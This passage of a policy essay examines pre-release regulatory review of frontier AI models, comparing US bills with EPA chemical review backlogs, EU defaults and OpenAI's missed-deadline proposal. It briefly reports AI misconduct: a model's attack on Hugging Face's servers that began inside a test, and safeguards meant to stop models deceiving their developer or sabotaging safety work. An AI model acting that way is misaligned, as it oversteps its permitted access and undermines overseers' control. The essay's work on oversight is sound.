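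According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run toward its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and outside analysts estimated in 2025 that only a few models exceeded it. The FRONTIER Act would count compute in a similar way. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the main run and 3 × 10²⁵ for later training would therefore exceed a 10²⁶ threshold.

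A developer might avoid the trigger by using a very large model to generate training data for a smaller one. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, only the smaller model's own training seems to count toward the compute threshold, even if it inherits many of the larger model's abilities. An emergency order under the bill would also cover later models trained substantially on the targeted model's outputs, and Congress could add the same wording to the definition of a frontier model. The July text lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Congress could allow both, since better training methods could make smaller models dangerous.

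Small updates are a problem if the law treats each one separately. Suppose the regulator has reviewed a model with a residual risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, and each update then raises the risk by 15 percent. No single update looks important, but after five the risk is slightly above 1 in 10,000, and after ten it is about 1 in 5,000.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report before it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). The FRONTIER Act has a similar duty and defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the weights, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning and adding a feature. The definition has no starting point for measuring the change. If developers had to compare each version with the last one the regulator reviewed, the fifth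 update in the example would count as a substantial modification. This would require more testing, since a developer would have to measure the total change even when the latest update was trivial. A regulator could limit the extra testing by requiring the comparison once a month rather than for every update.

A developer can also delay release and use the model internally. If the model speeds up the company's own research, the company gets much of the benefit without a launch. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test, showed that models can be dangerous before release. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards its framework requires for large-scale internal use. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every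 three months. The rule is sensible, but three months is a long time to wait when a model can break into another company's servers. More frequent reports would give the government a running account of unreleased products, and that information could leak.

Releasing a model to trusted partners first is often good practice, because fewer users usually means less misuse. OpenAI's framework counts such a program as a possible safeguard, according to another report in Fortune (2026). But it is hard to decide when a limited release becomes a deployment. Under the FRONTIER Act, third-party access does not count as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer could try to avoid the trigger by calling 300 corporate customers evaluators. A limit on the number of users, or a rule that paying customers are never evaluators, would be cruder than a test of purpose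 but much easier to enforce.

The bill handles confidential releases better. A developer may postpone its public report for security reasons only if it gives the report to the Commerce Department by the time the confidential release starts. Under a residual risk trigger, the regulator could likewise see the file well before the public does.

### A disputed launch at OpenAI

The clearest public dispute over whether a company followed its own rules concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. The company's framework requires safeguards meant to stop such models from deceiving the company or sabotaging its safety work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke SB 53, which requires companies to follow their published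 frameworks.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report, which it published at the same time as the model.

This doesn't prove bad faith. OpenAI wrote in the launch report that it was treating the model as High as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. A company trying to avoid the High classification could have argued that the model was below the threshold. But whatever the developer's motive, a regulator couldn't rely on a rule that the developer can interpret on launch day.

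Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month is a weaker example. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, attributes the change to competitive pressure. The new policy dropped the commitment to pause, but its Risk Reports later let METR challenge the company's conclusions.

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer that significantly changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days after the change. A company could therefore loosen its framework, release a model the next day and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change. A better rule would be that each model is held to the framework in force when its final testing begins, unless the developer makes the framework stricter. This would sometimes hold a company to a rule it has good reason to think is mistaken, so the regulator could grant exceptions and publish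 its reasons.

### Checks, penalties and protection

SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check whether they keep them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The Codex dispute began similarly, when an outside group compared two public documents. Such a comparison could not have revealed an unreported test result.

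Access to raw test results would help most against selective testing. A summary might describe the four tests a model passed and leave out a fifth that it failed. The FRONTIER Act would give the licensed assessors of the largest developers unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the assessors would have to disclose any significant limits on what they saw. Developers could also list their planned tests with the regulator before running them, so that a missing result would be obvious. Sharing raw results creates a security risk, because they may include working attack code or details of a dangerous pathogen, and each additional reader could leak them.

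Random audits deter concealment more strongly over time. Suppose the regulator audits one notice in five and finds half of the hidden problems in those. A developer that conceals something in a single notice has a 10 percent chance of getting caught. If it does so in nine notices over three years, its chance of getting caught at least once is 61 percent. With 40 notices a year, the regulator would have to do eight audits a year. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order extra assessments of the largest developers at any time, but only for stated purposes, such as validating earlier findings or monitoring significant changes in risk. Congress should add random selection to that list.

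Penalties have to be large enough to deter violations even when most go undetected. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that knowingly makes a false statement in its report on a model could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. Suppose the developer in the earlier example lies to avoid the 90-day review, and the review would have permanently cost it a tenth of the $740 million. The lie is worth $74 million. With a 10 percent chance of detection and 90 days of fines, the expected penalty is at most $9 million. A fine based on the model's revenue would be a stronger deterrent.

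Harsher fines also lead lawyers to make reports vague. The bill exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exemption is necessary to protect honest mistakes, but it also means that fines will do almost nothing to discourage optimistic risk estimates.

Employees are often the only people who know that a company ran a test and left out the result. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. It would let members of the public, presumably including employees, report safety incidents to the Commerce Department confidentially, but a suppressed test result isn't an incident. An AI law should let employees report suppressed results and protect them from dismissal when they do. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them takes time,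 but only a few thousand people have relevant knowledge, so the number of reports should be manageable.

Many of these measures favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over more revenue. In August, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules than SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also create an obstacle for competitors. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring outside assessors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a smaller company with a very capable model would then avoid the closest scrutiny without any planning.

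The law could also bar prosecutors and plaintiffs from using a company's early, honest report of high risk as an admission of fault, while leaving the company liable for any harm the model causes. This protection should end if the company releases the model without waiting for the regulator's response. Otherwise, companies could file reports just to limit their liability.

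## Review capacity and backlog

A developer that reports a high risk and waits for the regulator needs a response within weeks, because it may replace the model within months. Under TSCA, the EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical and usually takes much longer, although companies now file only about 200 full notices a year.

### The steps of an EPA review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the program twice in recent years. Its later report, *New Chemicals Program* (2025), divides a review into 13 steps. In the first few days, the EPA confirms receipt of the notice and screens it for gaps, such as an ambiguous chemical identity or missing information on worker exposure. The 90 days start only when the agency considers the notice complete.

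Chemists then check whether the chemical is already on the inventory and describe its properties. Other specialists work out where it would end up in the environment and how it could harm fish or people. Engineers estimate factory releases and worker exposure, and another group estimates exposure for consumers and the general population. The agency can calculate the risk only after these steps, because risk depends on both hazard and exposure. A case manager discusses the result with the company and proposes restrictions if necessary, and managers consider the proposal at a meeting. Finally, the agency either clears the chemical or issues an order, which the company normally signs.

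Many of these steps overlap, but the slowest one delays the risk calculation. An AI review would have the same weakness. One group could test a model's knowledge of biology while another attacked its safeguards, but nobody could finish the risk estimate until both groups were done.

### How long the reviews take

The earlier report, GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished less than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days. Depending on the year, 53 to 90 percent took more than 180 days. A tenth of the notices that companies filed in 2018 were still under review in May 2022. EPA officials dispute that they missed the deadlines, because in almost every case the company had agreed to suspend the review period.

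The backlog has hardly changed since. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm alert, put it at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. That total includes applications for exemptions.

The American Chemistry Council's *New Chemicals Analysis*, which counts only full notices, lists 446 active notices at the EPA in late May 2026. Of these, 409 had been under review for more than 90 days and 307 for a year or more. The council represents chemical manufacturers, which profit from faster approvals, and is lobbying for changes to the program. It takes its data from the EPA's public records and warns that they may contain discrepancies. The council's companion page, *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), gives 453 active notices in one place and 446 in another. The difference is too small to matter, and the council's count is broadly in line with the EPA's own figures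 from 2025.

There are some weak signs of improvement. Prero, Culleen and colleagues report in *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report* that 18 of the notices the EPA received in fiscal year 2025 got a decision in less than six months on average, compared with several years for notices in general. But these 18 were received and decided within the same fiscal year, so none could have waited more than 12 months, and the average leaves out every slow case. By their count, the agency completed 135 cases that year, down from 165 the year before, and the backlog grew by 19.

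### Little's law

A simple formula from queueing theory, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the size of a backlog with the time that each case takes:

cases waiting = arrivals per month × average wait in months

If the county safety officer in the canoe example receives ten trip assessments a month and finishes each one two months after it arrives, about 20 will be on the desk at any time. The formula holds whatever order the officer reads them in, as long as the pile stays roughly the same size.

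When the number of pending notices is fairly steady, dividing it by the number filed each month also gives the average wait. From November 2024 to August 2025, the number of notices under EPA review stayed between 409 and 436. Companies filed 138 notices in the ten months to the end of July, or about 14 a month. With 427 notices pending on 1 August, the average wait was about 31 months. The same calculation gives a rough wait for each stage, using the breakdown that the EPA published that month.

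| Where the notice was on 1 August 2025 | Notices | Average wait implied |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment at the EPA | 210 | 15 months |
| Risk management at the EPA | 84 | 6 months |
| With the company, which owes more information | 61 | 4 months |
| With the company, which has an order to sign | 72 | 5 months |
| All stages | 427 | 31 months |

Nearly a third of the total wait is therefore time the EPA spends waiting for the company. Even if every company had answered immediately, the average review would still have taken about 21 months.

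If 14 notices arrive each month, the EPA can have no more than about 42 open at a time and still meet a 90-day limit. The industry association's figures imply that 37 notices were less than 90 days old in May 2026, roughly what three months of new filings would produce, and that the other 409 were the backlog.

### Why the backlog formed

The EPA traces the problem to the 2016 amendments and estimates that the duty to make a finding on every notice increased its workload roughly fivefold. Industry and environmental groups disagree about how the agency should carry out this duty. The American Chemistry Council wants decisions within the statutory time and complains of restrictions without a clear scientific basis. An environmental health group told GAO that speed is the wrong way to judge the program because the law is meant to ensure a thorough evaluation before a chemical reaches the market.

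The fivefold increase can't be the whole explanation, because the number of notices companies filed has since fallen by more than half, from 450 in fiscal year 2017 to 192 in 2024, according to the EPA. Over the same period, the number of notices the agency closed, including withdrawals, fell from 485 to 216. Its decisions also became stricter. Of the 402 chemicals it dealt with in 2019, it allowed 267 without restrictions, compared with only 20 of 145 in 2023. Imposing restrictions takes longer than clearing a chemical because the agency has to draft an order and the company has to agree to it. The stricter standard probably explains part of the slowdown, and an AI regulator that expects to attach conditions to most releases should hire enough staff for the extra work.

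The EPA puts staff shortages first among the causes. The office that handles both new and existing chemicals had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees in fiscal year 2022 and estimated that it needed 374. The shortage was far worse among human health assessors. The New Chemicals Division had two of them in June 2022, and companies sent it 513 notices and exemption applications that year. That is about one file per assessor every working day, although contractors draft parts of the assessments. The agency planned to expand to about 11 assessors, but new ones need long training before they can work alone.

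Industry representatives agree that EPA is short of staff, and told GAO that departures had made its decisions slower and less consistent. The inspector general still listed staffing as a problem in May 2026 (National Law Review, *EPA’s FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*, 2026).

The EPA's computer systems add to the delay. In 2022 the agency described the system behind its reviews as unreliable and signed a contract to modernize it, but officials were still calling their systems "unstable" and "antiquated" in GAO's 2025 report. Eight of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed for the report had run into errors when filing. One spent six weeks on technical problems before the EPA accepted its notice as complete, and statistics on the 90-day limit don't include that time.

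The two sides disagree most about incomplete files. When a company sends missing or late information, the EPA often has to redo its risk assessment, sometimes more than once, and each round can add months. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the agency completed 178 first assessments and 80 reworked ones, so nearly a third were reworked. The environmental group said the agency could reduce delays if companies sent better files at the start. But 12 of the 19 manufacturers wanted the EPA to explain its process or requirements more clearly, and one said Canada gives companies a more complete list.

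Both complaints are probably justified, because TSCA sets no minimum package of tests. A company can honestly believe that its file is complete and then learn that a reviewer needs something else. In December 2024 the EPA issued a rule partly to reduce rework. Environmental and labor groups have challenged the rule in court, arguing among other things that it lets some persistent toxic chemicals qualify for quicker reviews.

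An AI regulator should publish a list of required evidence before it accepts its first file. Late information will be a bigger problem than it is in chemical reviews, because a developer may strengthen a filter during the review, and nobody should discourage that. If the file has separate parts on capabilities and safeguards, as OpenAI's internal reports do, the regulator would have to reopen only the safeguards part when a filter changes.

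Nobody has measured how much of the delay each cause accounts for, and the EPA may not be able to find out. GAO compared the New Chemicals Division with 13 recommended management practices and found that the division followed six at least partially. It followed none of the practices for building and using evidence about its own performance. The EPA accepted GAO's two recommendations, but both were still open in February 2026, according to GAO's summary page.

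### What the delays cost

Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers in GAO's 2025 report said they had experienced delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed relations with customers, ten that it had cost them money, and six that it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was small and GAO did not check all the claims, but they are believable. Nine companies were also frustrated that they couldn't tell where their file was in the review, a problem a regulator could fix cheaply.

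Industry groups also told GAO that delay can be dangerous, because new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace and a slow review keeps people exposed to the older product. This is sometimes true of AI, for example when a new version of a model has the same abilities and better safeguards. But it is a poor argument for releasing a more capable model quickly, because the old model's users did not face the new model's risks.

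### An invented AI regulator

Suppose developers submit 30 frontier models a year for full review, and the regulator has two teams that each finish 12 a year. The backlog grows by six models a year. After three years it reaches 18, and a developer that submits a model then waits nine months for the review to start, by which time the model may be obsolete.

A third team raises capacity to 36 reviews a year, which is enough to handle incoming reviews but leaves room for only six extra. If the regulator hires that team after three years, it will need another three years to clear the backlog.

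Even without a backlog, there would be delays, because models don't arrive at regular intervals. Developers often respond to each other's launches, and some reviews take much longer than others. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times, gives these results:

| Teams | Reviews per year | Share of capacity in use | Average wait for a free team |
|---|---|---|---|
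| 2 | 24 | More than 100% | Grows every year |
| 3 | 36 | 83% | About six weeks |
| 4 | 48 | 63% | About one week |

The fourth team removes most of the wait, although all four would be idle more than a third of the time. Legislators who fund only enough teams for the average number of releases will therefore get long delays. The length of each review also matters. A team that finishes 12 models a year takes a month on each, so a 30-day limit like the one in Executive Order 14409 would leave no time for a model to wait for a team.

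Thirty frontier model releases a year is a realistic figure for late 2026. Leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, and six companies that each released one every ten weeks would produce 31 a year.

### The capacity of the AI testing bodies

Public figures on government AI testing bodies are sparse and at least a year old, and none of these bodies exists mainly to review releases. Suppose each team in the example has 15 people and costs $10 million a year, including computing. In 2024, Congress allotted up to $10 million to the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025. That is enough for one team at most. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025, but it also does research and has no power to make a developer wait. The EU AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on other matters, such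 as promoting AI in industry, so far fewer could examine a Model Report in depth.

A regulator can't quickly add capacity for classified tests, even with more money. When the Commerce Department reorganized CAISI in 2025, it put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations. The hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified, so they need staff with security clearances, as well as computers that can protect both the test questions and a company's model. Clearances can take many months. A regulator with three good teams but one secure facility could run only one classified test at a time.

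A regulator can have many employees and still lack review capacity if it is short of one kind of specialist. The EPA's chemicals office had about 300 employees but only two health assessors, and every file needed one. For AI, the scarce specialist may be a biologist who understands language models, holds a security clearance and will accept a government salary.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Of the available options, reviewing fewer models in full would save the regulator the most time. In the two-stage design described earlier, 40 releases led to 15 short notices and five full reviews. If a notice takes a team a week and a full review takes a month, the total is about eight and a half months of work, so one team could manage it and a second would provide spare capacity.

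One chemical manufacturer made a similar proposal to GAO, suggesting that the EPA group chemicals by risk and review the safer ones faster. The agency already has a faster track for low-volume exemptions, with mixed results. Between March and August 2025, pending exemption applications fell from 140 to 112, while pending full notices stayed at 427. The American Chemistry Council complained in 2026 that only the exemption track was making progress. When the same people handle both tracks, easy cases can take time away from hard ones, which are the reason for having an AI regulator. A separate team for full reviews would prevent this.

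Reviewers can also reuse earlier work. In 2022 the EPA began standardizing its reviews of new biofuels, replacing six risk assessments with one combined report, and it later extended the approach to a group of electric vehicle battery materials. Similarly, if a developer's new model uses the same account bans and weight security as the last one, the regulator could reuse its earlier findings on those safeguards and test only what has changed. It should still confirm that the old safeguards work on the new model, because a more capable model may find ways around them or attract more determined attackers.

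Fees are the obvious way to pay for more teams. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026) reports that fees provide about a quarter of the New Chemicals Program's funding. AI developers could afford to cover a much larger share. If they paid the whole amount, three teams at $10 million each would cost them $1 million per release, which a model that earns $3 billion a year brings in every three hours.

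The EPA's experience shows two problems with fees. The 2016 law allowed the agency to recover up to 25 percent of the cost of carrying out TSCA, but its first fee rule brought in only about 13 percent of a cost estimate that the agency itself called artificially low. The power to charge fees also expires unless Congress renews it. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) explains that a temporary spending law extended it only to 11 December 2026, after Congress put off wider changes to TSCA as the midterm elections approached. *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (Environmental Law Institute, 2026) finds broad agreement that the EPA needs adequate funding, but notes that renewal could also lead to changes in the law itself. An AI regulator would be more secure with permanent fees that rise automatically with the number of releases.

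The newest option is to let AI do part of the review. The EPA already uses predictive models to estimate a chemical's effects when it has no laboratory data. An AI system could check a developer's file for gaps on the day it arrives, rerun the published tests and search thousands of transcripts for attacks that got past a filter. Each of those jobs would otherwise take a specialist days. The reviewing system may share the blind spots of the model it examines, especially if the same company built both, so human reviewers would need to recheck a random sample of its work and make the final judgment.

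Some automation may be unavoidable because AI is also speeding up developers. If releases doubled to 60 a year, three teams that each finish 12 reviews a year would fall behind by 24 models a year. To keep up, each team would have to finish 20 reviews, or the regulator would have to find two more teams with the same rare skills.

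## What happens when the regulator misses its deadline

A law that makes companies wait for a regulator also needs a default rule for what they may do if the regulator doesn't finish in time. The default matters more when reviews are often late, and the EPA finishes few of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days. The law governing those reviews, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), has had two opposite defaults, so its record offers some evidence of how much the choice of default matters.

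### TSCA before and after 2016

Under the original law, according to GAO, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after it filed its notice unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk and took action. The EPA dropped about 80 percent of notices from review in those years, though not always because it ran out of time. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 reform and later ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told senators in March 2026 that the agency was sometimes reasonably confident about a chemical's safety, and that at other times the 90 days ran out before it could act (transcript, Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). The EPA's published totals don't separate the two groups.

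Since 2016, a company has had to wait for an affirmative determination from the EPA, however long that takes. The current statute on govinfo sets a small penalty for lateness. The EPA must refund the company's fee, unless it certifies that the company withheld required information or unduly delayed the review, and it still has to make the decision. The 2016 reform also helped companies with low-risk chemicals, which can start as soon as the EPA makes a favourable finding, without waiting out the 90 days.

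The refund puts little pressure on the EPA because companies almost always agree to suspend the review period. They have good reason to, since a company that insists on a decision by day 90 risks a finding that the EPA has too little information, which requires the agency to limit the chemical by order. The law also lets the EPA extend a review by up to 90 days in total, but the agency has to publish its reasons and the company can challenge them in court. By early 2023 the EPA had used this power only once since the reform, because of the 2019 government shutdown. Agreed suspensions don't count toward the 90-day limit, so a review can last for years without the agency formally missing a deadline.

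The EPA now restricts a much larger share of new chemicals. The older figures here come from the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*.

| | 1979 to June 2016 | Fiscal years 2013 to 2015 | June 2016 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 40,151 filed | 1,883 filed | 2,267 completed |
| Orders that restrict or block the chemical | 1,729 (4%) | 98 (5%) | 1,024 (45%) |
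| New use rules without an order | 1,557 (4%) | 383 (20%) | Counted as unrestricted |
| Withdrawn | 2,082 in the face of EPA action (5%) | 171 in the face of EPA action (9%) | 466 for any reason (21%) |

The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, reported in *Pace and outcomes of EPA new chemical reviews* that about half of the first reviews under the new law already ended in an order. The before-and-after comparison is rough, partly because the newer column includes notices for microbes and for new uses of known chemicals. Before the reform, the EPA also relied more on a milder tool, the significant new use rule, which leaves the company's planned use alone but requires a new notice for other uses. The agency now counts a chemical with only such a rule as unrestricted. That may be why Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for an industry coalition at the March hearing, put the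 share of new chemicals with some restriction at 85 to 90 percent.

The new default can't explain the whole increase, because in the same reform Congress also barred the EPA from considering costs and required an order whenever information is insufficient. The agency's strictness has also varied a lot under the new default. By GAO's count, the EPA restricted or blocked 283 of the 322 chemicals it decided on in 2017 (88 percent), but only 53 of 292 in 2019 (18 percent). Requiring a decision ensures that somebody examines every chemical, but it doesn't make the examination strict.

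The default is again in dispute. A Senate draft discussed at the March hearing would set new review periods and faster tracks for familiar chemicals. Senator Alex Padilla objected that in several circumstances it would let unreviewed chemicals onto the market because an understaffed EPA had missed a deadline. Freedhoff compared this to the 1976 law, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*. The law firm, which employs Engler, disagrees and finds only one such route in the draft, a "stewardship pathway" that would limit a chemical to the uses in the company's filing and bind everyone in the supply chain to an enforceable plan. If the firm is right, the draft would allow only conditional release after a missed deadline, which is much safer than the old rule.

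### Silence in European law

REACH has two defaults, and both favour the company. One applies when a company registers a substance. ECHA has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete, and if it raises no objection in that time, the company may start production. The check covers whether the required items are present, not whether the data are adequate or the substance is safe. Any closer evaluation comes later, if at all, which helps explain how so many substances with weak dossiers reached the market. The same default would work badly for frontier AI, because a developer could pass the check by submitting every required test result, even if the results showed that the model was dangerous.

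The other default applies to substances of very high concern. A ban on one of these substances takes effect on its "sunset date", but a company that applied for authorisation in time may keep using the substance until the European Commission decides, even if that takes years.

Chromium trioxide shows how long such a wait can last. Factories use it for chrome plating, and it can cause lung cancer in workers. A group of suppliers applied for authorisation in May 2015 on behalf of many users. ECHA's committees gave their opinions in September 2016, but the sunset date passed on 21 September 2017 without a decision. The European Parliament objected to a draft authorisation in March 2019. The Commission granted most of the request on 18 December 2020, after users had kept using the chemical for almost 39 months past the sunset date.

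Parliament sued, and on 20 April 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of the authorisation. It found that the Commission had approved uses without enough information about workers' exposure to assess the risks properly. The court kept the annulled parts in force for up to a year to give the Commission time to decide again, so the companies were still using the substance almost eight years after the application.

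This default is more defensible than it looks from the dates. The factories were already running when the substance went on the list, and a sudden stop would have closed them because the Commission was slow. An unreleased frontier model, by contrast, has no existing users to protect. The closest AI equivalent is an update to a model already on the market, where a sensible default would hold back the new version during the review and let customers keep using the old one.

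Under Article 36 of GDPR, if the hospital with the facial recognition cameras has heard nothing when the eight weeks end, it can switch them on. The silence doesn't mean the data protection authority has found the cameras lawful, and the authority can still investigate or ban them later. Because the authority has to reply only if it objects, the hospital also can't tell whether anyone opened the file. Requiring an AI regulator to state, on the day of the deadline, whether it has finished its review could avoid this ambiguity.

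### OpenAI's missed-deadline clause

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the full text of its June blueprint, proposes a default close to the original TSCA rule. The most capable models would need an evaluation by CAISI before public release, and the law would set a period for completing it. If CAISI did not finish in time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could "deploy without penalty". If CAISI did finish, its evaluation would lead only to recommendations.

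OpenAI's reason is that the process shouldn't discourage iterative deployment, its term for releasing models in frequent steps and learning from how people use them. The company also says CAISI should first get permanent legal status, funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers, and that the evaluations should become mandatory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that the blueprint's evaluation "binds least when capacity is thinnest". If five developers submit models in the same month, CAISI will finish some evaluations late, and those models will be released before theirs are complete. She calls this an inversion of the usual precautionary logic, because whether the public gets an untested model depends on the regulator's workload.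 She suggests either matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing the automatic green light with a time-limited extension.

OpenAI's condition would solve part of this problem, since a well-funded agency would miss fewer deadlines. Khan notes that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. At $10 million per team, that would pay for ten review teams if CAISI did nothing else, which is more than enough for 30 models a year. But she thinks the main constraint at that level would be the cost of classified computing and of scarce experts, for whom CAISI would compete with industry pay. Too little money for either would make the deadlines harder to meet. A regulator with enough capacity for the year can also fall behind in a busy month.

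Mowshowitz makes a different case for the clause. He writes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that "it seems hard to argue" with making an evaluation mandatory if it has a fixed time limit and can't block a release by itself. If the results were alarming, he expects that the government would act and the major developers would cooperate whatever the law said. That may well be true, but if the deadline passes before CAISI tests the safeguards, there may be no results to act on.

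It is also somewhat inconsistent to deny a regulator the power to refuse a release but let it delay one indefinitely by not finishing its review. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of the decision is a legitimate aim. She adds that developers would still have to disclose findings and would remain liable for severe harm, but neither disclosure nor liability would undo a catastrophe.

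The clause has no exception for delays that the developer causes, a flaw that would be easy to fix. A company could answer questions slowly, submit new safeguards in the last week, or file when it knows CAISI is busy, and then release the model on time. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse raised the same worry about chemical companies at the March hearing. TSCA's refund rule has a suitable exception, which lets the EPA keep the fee if the company caused the delay. An AI law could pause the review period while the regulator waits for information it requested in writing.

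### Five defaults for the same late review

Suppose a developer files a complete case on 1 March and the regulator has 30 days. By 31 March it has tested how much the model knows about biology, but it hasn't finished trying to get past the safeguards. This is what each default would do next:

| Default | If the model is safe | If the safeguards have a serious gap |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | No delay | The public gets the flawed model |
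| Automatic hold | A delay of unknown length | Nobody gets the model until the regulator decides |
| One 30-day extension | A delay of up to 30 days | The regulator has a fair chance of finding the gap first |
| Release under provisional conditions | Some customers wait or get fewer features | Misuse is possible but harder |
| Escalation to a named official | A delay of perhaps a week | Depends on the official's judgment |

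Automatic release puts all the pressure on the regulator. This helps if the regulator is merely slow, but much less if it has too few biologists to finish the review in time. Automatic release also gives reviewers a reason to start with the easy cases and let the deadline pass on the hard ones.

An automatic hold protects the public best in the short run, but a frontier model would be obsolete long before a wait as long as TSCA's ended. Senator Kevin Cramer told the March hearing about a company that labels its newest products "non-TSCA" because it develops them for every market except the United States. He didn't name the company, but Engler also said that many members of his coalition had given up on the American market. An AI developer might also launch abroad first. The hold would then do little to protect Americans from misuse, since an attacker in another country could use the model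 against American targets.

A single extension is a reasonable compromise if the regulator can't get around the limit. TSCA's 90-day cap on extensions failed because companies could agree to suspensions outside it, and they had little choice but to agree. An AI law should count agreed suspensions toward the limit, except while the developer still owes the regulator information. Engler thought companies "don't want bad decisions faster" and care most about predictable timelines. A fixed 60-day maximum would make timelines predictable, but the law would still have to specify what happens if the regulator hasn't decided by then.

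The regulator can base provisional conditions on what it has learned so far. In the example, it knows that the model is strong in biology but not whether the filters hold. It could allow release on condition that the developer blocks advanced biology questions for everyone except vetted laboratories, keeps full logs and reports any successful attack within a day. The law would have to list standard conditions in advance, because a regulator too busy to finish a review won't have time to negotiate them. TSCA already lets a company sell a chemical under an order while it produces the missing data. Conditions can reduce a risk while an assessment continues, but the chromium ruling is a warning against using them as a substitute for the assessment.

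Escalation makes a named official, such as the director of CAISI, responsible for signing a decision within a week and publishing the reasons. An official who has to sign is less likely to let a file sit unnoticed. But the official would know no more about the safeguards than the reviewers do, and would be lobbied by a company with a great deal of money at stake. If the official doesn't sign either, there is still no decision, so escalation needs one of the other defaults as a backup.

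### What a month's delay is worth

An invented example helps show when a hold is worth its cost. Suppose the regulator needs 30 more days to finish, and holding deployment that long costs $300 million, about a month's revenue for a model that earns $3.6 billion a year. The review might prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, equivalent to 100,000 deaths valued at $10 million each.

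value of finishing the review = reduction in the chance of catastrophe × $1 trillion

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Value of finishing the review | Net result of a 30-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | $200 million | Loss of $100 million |
| About 1 in 3,300 | $300 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Gain of $700 million |

The regulator won't know which row applies. If it is sure the true figure is either 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 1,000, the hold is worthwhile as long as there is at least a one in eight chance that the figure is 1 in 1,000.

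These reductions are large compared with the risk from the hypothetical model in earlier sections. That model's residual risk was 1 in 20,000 a year by the central estimate, so even a perfect review would be worth at most $50 million over a year. Its entire inherent risk was 1 in 1,000, so a review could reduce risk by that much only if the safeguards did not work at all. Most of the value of a late review therefore comes from the possibility that a safeguard has failed without the developer noticing, as Anthropic's filters did on its contractors' platforms.

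The calculation leaves out a good deal. Most importantly, it assumes that without a hold, nobody finishes the review. If instead the developer releases the model on time, the regulator finishes 30 days later, and the developer then repairs or withdraws the model, a hold would prevent only 30 days of extra risk. If the 1 in 1,000 is an annual figure and attacks are spread evenly over the year, preventing that risk is worth about $82 million, far less than the $300 million cost. OpenAI's clause doesn't mention finishing a late evaluation after release. Requiring this would cost developers little and recover much of what the clause gives up, provided that somebody acts on the result.

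None of this works for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. A hold on their release is therefore worth the full $1 billion in the high case. The same is partly true of a closed model whose weights are easy to steal.

The $300 million is also only the developer's loss. Some of those sales would come later and some would go to competitors, so society as a whole doesn't lose them. But customers go a month without a better model, and if the model can find software flaws, defenders lose a month of using it to patch them. The estimate of harm is equally incomplete. Many people would pay more than the expected value to avoid a disaster that kills 100,000 people at once, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of developers building better safeguards because they know a regulator will test them. Above all, nobody can measure whether a review reduces the risk by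 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 1,000.

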